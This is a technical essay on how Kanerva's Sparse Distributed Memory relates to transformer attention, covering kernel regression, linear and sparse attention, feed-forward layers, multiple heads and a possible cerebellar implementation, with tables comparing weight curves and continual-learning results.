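The factor exp(β) is the same for every key, so it cancels from the weights. On unit vectors, softmax attention is therefore exactly the kernel regression that Santos and colleagues describe, with a Gaussian kernel. An SDM read, before the majority rule, is also a kernel regression, with the overlap as its kernel. The 2021 result then amounts to a similarity between these two kernels. For 64 bits and a radius of 11, the Gaussian has a width of 0.26. The overlap falls to zero at a distance of about 1.17, or 4.5 widths, while a typical unrelated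 pattern is at 1.41.

SDM also has an exact relationship to linear attention, a cheaper variant that leaves out the exponential. Linear attention multiplies each value by its key, adds the results into one matrix and reads the matrix with the query. Let b(x) be a list of r numbers, with a 1 for each neuron within the radius of x and a 0 for every other neuron. Writing and reading an SDM are then

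M = Σ_i v_i b(k_i)ᵀ

M b(q) = Σ_i v_i (b(k_i)·b(q))

The inner product b(k_i)·b(q) counts the neurons that the pattern and the query share, and this count is the pattern's weight. SDM is therefore linear attention with b(x) in place of x. This holds for any placement of the neurons and follows from the write and read equations in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*.

Softmax attention has the same form if we ignore the division by the sum of the weights. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) expands exp(k·q) as the sum of (k·q)^m/m! over all m. Each power of k·q is an inner product of longer vectors, whose entries are products of the original components, so the exponential corresponds to an infinite list of features. SDM uses a finite list of random yes-or-no features instead. Its weights are nearly those of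 softmax attention, but it works like linear attention, with a memory whose size does not grow with the text.

The number of features strongly affects recall. With random keys of d dimensions, Zhong and colleagues calculate that the noise in plain linear attention exceeds the signal once the memory holds more than about d items. In the recall test where softmax attention and the cell-based memory of Dennis and colleagues made no errors, linear attention answered only 34 percent of questions correctly with 512 stored pairs. The cell memory needed 1,694 arithmetic operations per token in this part of the model, compared with about 2.1 million for softmax, but it needs a large table for each head.

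Bricken and Pehlevan write that softmax emerges in SDM "with no additional computational cost", because each neuron only has to be inside or outside the radius. This is reasonable for a brain, whose neurons all work at once. An ordinary computer has to do the work of checking millions of neurons instead.

### Similarity, separation and projection

Millidge and colleagues proposed describing a memory by how it measures similarity and how it separates strong matches from weak ones. Their version also has a third step, projection, which applies the resulting weights to the contents that the memory returns.

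| Memory | Similarity | Separation | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Hopfield network | Dot product | None | Patterns |
| Modern Hopfield network | Dot product | Softmax | Patterns |
| Attention | Dot product of learned queries and keys | Softmax | Learned values |
| SDM, counted by neuron | Hamming distance to each neuron | Threshold | Counters |
| SDM, counted by pattern | Hamming distance to each pattern | Overlap | Pointers |

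The match between SDM and attention concerns the separation step. But Millidge and colleagues found that once separation is strong enough, the choice of similarity measure mostly determines whether a memory retrieves the right item. Replacing the dot product with Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between components, helped their networks recall more half-masked images. The improvement was largest on Tiny ImageNet, the most complex of their three image collections.

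A transformer learns its similarity measure through its query and key matrices, and this measure can differ completely between heads. Kanerva's SDM uses a fixed measure, Hamming distance, so it has no counterpart to that learning. The match therefore covers the part of attention that all heads share.

### Whether the cutoff makes SDM a form of sparse attention

Sparse attention gives most items a weight of exactly zero, as SDM does beyond its cutoff. Santos and colleagues show that several sparse replacements for softmax are kernel regressions with weights proportional to

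(1 − |k − q|²/h²)^r

up to the distance h and zero beyond it. The function sparsemax has r = 1, and the related entmax functions have larger values of r. As r grows, with h growing to match, the curve approaches the Gaussian of softmax.

We can compare these curves with SDM for 64 bits and a radius of 11. The last column uses r = 3, the largest value Santos and colleagues tested. Its cutoff is at 24 bits, the first even distance at which SDM has no overlap. All weights are relative to an exact match.

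| Distance in bits | SDM | Softmax, β = 14.4 | Sparse kernel, r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.0096 | 0.011 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.000009 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0 |

Inside the cutoff, SDM is much closer to softmax. To match it, r would have to be about 12 at a distance of 2 bits and about 6 at 22 bits. Outside the cutoff, SDM behaves like sparse attention. Overall, it would most closely resemble softmax truncated at a fixed distance.

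Fixed cutoffs did poorly in most of the experiments by Santos and colleagues, which used Memory Mosaics, the transformer relative built on kernel regression. Their fixed-cutoff function was normalized ReLU, which has r = 1 and the same h for every query. If no key is within h, it divides zero by zero, much as an SDM read can find no neurons. Sparsemax also has r = 1 but adjusts h to each query so that some key always gets weight. One test involved learning the rules of artificial languages from examples. With 1,000 training examples, normalized ReLU reached 84.3 percent accuracy, sparsemax 94.2 and softmax 93.9. With 40,000, sparsemax and softmax tied at 95.4 and normalized ReLU reached 93.3.

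Results on long sequences were less clear. On a recall task with sequences 64 times longer than in training, normalized ReLU averaged 31 percent accuracy over three runs, but its best run reached 94 percent. Softmax restricted to the 32 nearest keys averaged 5 percent. A fixed cutoff can evidently exclude items far from the query in a long context, but training does not reliably find a good one. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The results favour an SDM whose radius adapts to the query, as in Keeler's version, over one with a fixed radius, as in Kanerva's.

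### Weights and the lengths of values

Bricken and Pehlevan use SDM to warn against relying on a head's attention weights to show which words influenced its output, as researchers often do. GPT-2 has many long value vectors with small weights, so a word with little weight can still contribute a great deal. Bricken and Pehlevan criticize several studies for overlooking this, including the paper that introduced the transformer.

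The warning is sound, but multiplying each weight by the length of its value only partly solves the problem. Two long values that point in opposite directions cancel, so neither influences the output much. The output also passes through another learned matrix, which can shrink one direction and stretch another. Removing a word's value and measuring how the model's prediction changes would be more direct.

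The warning also doesn't depend on SDM, because it follows from the formula for a weighted average. Bricken and Pehlevan list normalized values among SDM's predictions in their conclusion, but a footnote allows pointers of other lengths if they belong to a different space from the addresses. Their GPT-2 experiment, in which normalizing the values left performance unchanged, is therefore weak evidence about whether attention works like SDM.

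### Feed-forward layers as long-term memory

Between attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and contain about two thirds of the model's parameters. Bricken and Pehlevan interpret these as the long-term memory that attention lacks. A simple feed-forward layer computes

output = Σ_j v_j · f(a_j·x)

where x is the input, a_j and v_j are learned vectors and f is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This has the form of an SDM read, with a_j as the address of a neuron, v_j as its contents and f in place of the threshold.

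In some ways, feed-forward layers resemble SDM more closely than attention does. Like SDM, and unlike attention layers, they have a fixed set of neurons, and many training examples contribute to the contents of each. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* describes a trade-off in which attention recalls current patterns more accurately, while feed-forward layers retain information from beyond the current text but with more noise.

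As evidence, Bricken and Pehlevan cite work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who replaced feed-forward layers with extra keys and values that stay the same for every text. The modified models performed about as well, so attention over fixed keys and values can do the job of a feed-forward layer. This doesn't establish that ordinary feed-forward layers use the same method, because the replacement weighted its values with softmax and ordinary layers don't.

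Zhong and colleagues calculate the noise in a read under ReLU and exponential weighting when keys and values are random and the query equals a stored key. With 64 dimensions and 1,024 items, their formulas give noise whose squared length is about 8 times the signal's for ReLU and less than a thousandth of the signal's for the exponential. They suggest that imprecision may be useful in feed-forward layers because it lets unrelated facts share the same neurons. In support, they cite an Anthropic experiment in which a more selective activation function made neurons easier to interpret but lowered scores on a test of factual knowledge.

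Another difference is how many neurons respond. Millidge and colleagues argue that a network of this kind can recall an exact memory only if very few neurons are active, and otherwise acts as a feature detector. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* cites findings that up to 90 percent of neurons in later feed-forward layers are inactive. That leaves at least 10 percent active, compared with about 0.04 percent in Kanerva's sample memory.

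The same paper tested a feed-forward network modified to be more like SDM. The network keeps only its most active neurons on, scales inputs and weights to length 1, has no bias terms and allows only positive weights. The researchers trained it on CIFAR10 photographs two classes at a time, without returning to earlier classes, and then tested it on all ten. Ordinary networks tend to forget the earlier classes under these conditions.

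| Network with 10,000 neurons | Accuracy on all ten classes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network with ReLU | 21% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects important weights | 65% |
| SDM-like network | 71% |
| FlyModel, a model of a fruit-fly circuit | 82% |
| SDM-like network with EWC | 86% |
| Network trained on all classes together | 93% |

FlyModel is a variant of SDM, although its developers did not know this. In a smaller, 1,000-neuron version of the SDM-like network, removing the normalization or adding a bias term reduced accuracy from 63 to 20 percent.

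These results show that SDM's features can protect old memories. They are also evidence against treating ordinary feed-forward layers as SDMs, because the ordinary network lacked that protection. The networks had one hidden layer and received images that another network had processed into 256 numbers. When the researchers trained the SDM-like layers together with the image-processing network, many neurons stopped responding and the system no longer learned continually. No one has tested whether the modifications would help inside a language model.

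### Several heads and several continuations

Suppose B and Z follow A equally often in a sequence. Bricken and Pehlevan propose that one attention head could learn the transition from A to B and another the transition from A to Z, so that together they give both continuations equal probability. They suggest this could explain why heads attend to different inputs and why some heads are redundant after training.

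The argument works better for SDM than for attention. If an SDM stores B and Z under the same address, the votes tie wherever the two pointers differ, and the majority rule destroys the information about both. Storing them in separate memories would avoid this. Attention has no majority rule, so a single head can return the average of B and Z. If the two vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and later layers can recognize both.

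Other theories explain multiple heads without mentioning probabilities. Zhong and colleagues point out that each head compares a different part of the query and key, so a layer can measure several kinds of similarity at once. Tang and Xie (2026), in *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers*, treat heads as parallel reads from an external memory. They present the equivalence as exact, but their proof covers only attention whose values also serve as keys, because it scores each query against the stored values. Neither account requires different heads to represent different continuations, and Bricken and Pehlevan did not test whether heads do this.

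### The cerebellum

Kanerva noticed that SDM resembles the wiring of the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Bricken and Pehlevan conclude that the cerebellum could implement something close to attention.

In this account, mossy fibres carry the query to the granule cells, which act as SDM's neurons and fire if the query is close enough to their addresses. Each granule cell connects to thousands of Purkinje cells, and the connection strengths serve as its counters. During a write, climbing fibres deliver the pointer to the Purkinje cells, and the connections from active granule cells change. During a read, each Purkinje cell sums its inputs and fires if the total is high enough, which gives one bit of the result. The mushroom body of the fruit fly has a very similar layout, and no cell in either circuit would have to calculate an exponential.

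Bricken and Pehlevan acknowledge that SDM does not explain where the inputs come from, how the mossy and climbing fibres coordinate their timing, or how Purkinje cells can store the time intervals associated with memories.

Granule cells also have few inputs, so they cannot compare a whole address. Bricken and Pehlevan cite a design by Jaeckel that allows for this, but changing how neurons respond also changes the weights. In Jaeckel's related ten-bit design, a pattern shares a given active neuron with the query only if the two agree at all ten of its bits. For long addresses, its relative weight is therefore about

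((1 + ρ)/2)¹⁰

The local β of this curve rises from 5 for close patterns to 10 for orthogonal ones, with no cutoff at an intermediate distance. The curve is roughly exponential near the query, but Bricken and Pehlevan compared a different curve with softmax, so a more realistic model of the cerebellum would need its own comparison.

Neuroscientists have proposed other locations for this kind of memory. Gershman and colleagues place keys in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and values in the neocortex. They also describe a proposal by Kozachkov and colleagues that astrocytes, brain cells that are not neurons, help compute attention. The cerebellar account shows that a known type of circuit could produce weights like attention's, but it is not evidence that the brain uses attention, or that it would do so in the cerebellum.

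### Learned keys and separate queries

A pattern's overlap with the query depends only on the distance between the two, so correlations among the patterns leave it unchanged. Correlated keys are therefore less of a problem for the weights than a common objection to the SDM interpretation suggests. The objection is that a transformer's keys are learned and correlated, whereas Kanerva's addresses are random. Correlations do make the reference values of β unreliable.

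SDM can work with real, correlated data if its neurons move to where the patterns are, but this weakens the argument that its weights match softmax. The derivation of the overlap assumes that neurons cover the space evenly. If they cluster, two patterns at the same distance from a query can share different numbers of neurons with it, so the weight no longer depends on distance alone.

In SDM's retrieval theory, a query is a damaged copy of a stored address, and the memory should find the original. A transformer computes queries and keys with different matrices, so a word's query need not resemble its own key. A pronoun's query might be closest to the key of the noun it refers to, although neither word is a noisy version of the other. In such cases it is unclear what the critical distance would measure.

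Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Hopfield Network* that an associative memory using a fixed measure of similarity may retrieve the wrong item. For example, "click" is close to "tap" in meaning, to "clique" in sound and to "clock" in spelling. They define the correct item as the one most likely to have produced the query, and their network learns its similarity measure from examples.

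One possible reply is that SDM describes only what happens after the transformer has computed its queries and keys. Training must then place each query near the right key. The memory by Dennis and colleagues works this way, with separate matrices that learn to send a query and its key to the same cell. Memory Mosaics show that a model can even use the same vectors as queries and keys. In the artificial-language test, with 40,000 examples, the softmax version reached 95.4 percent accuracy and a standard transformer reached 95.5 percent. This reply preserves the match between the weights, but SDM then doesn't explain why a particular item is relevant, because that depends on the learned matrices.

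### Stacked layers and the purpose of a read

SDM receives its addresses and pointers from outside. In a transformer, only the first layer works on representations of the input words. Every later layer computes its keys and values from the output of earlier layers. Bricken and Pehlevan say this difference "remains to be reconciled". They suggest that SDM could also benefit from a hierarchy, but do not explain how it would learn the higher-level addresses.

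Repeated SDM reads are a poor substitute for transformer layers. Every read uses the same memory and its result replaces the query, whereas each layer has different keys and values and adds its result to the word's existing representation. The retrieval tests therefore do not show what a stack of attention layers would do.

Even within one layer, weights like SDM's do not imply that the layer is recalling a stored item. In one of the tasks by Smart and colleagues, the clean vectors all lay in an 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional space, and the best way to denoise a vector was to project it onto that subspace and shrink it. The softmax model learned to do this almost as well as a linear one. It used a β of about 0.19 on dot products, small enough for softmax to behave much like a linear function. The model used the same formula as retrieval to estimate the subspace from all the context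 vectors, without recalling any one of them.
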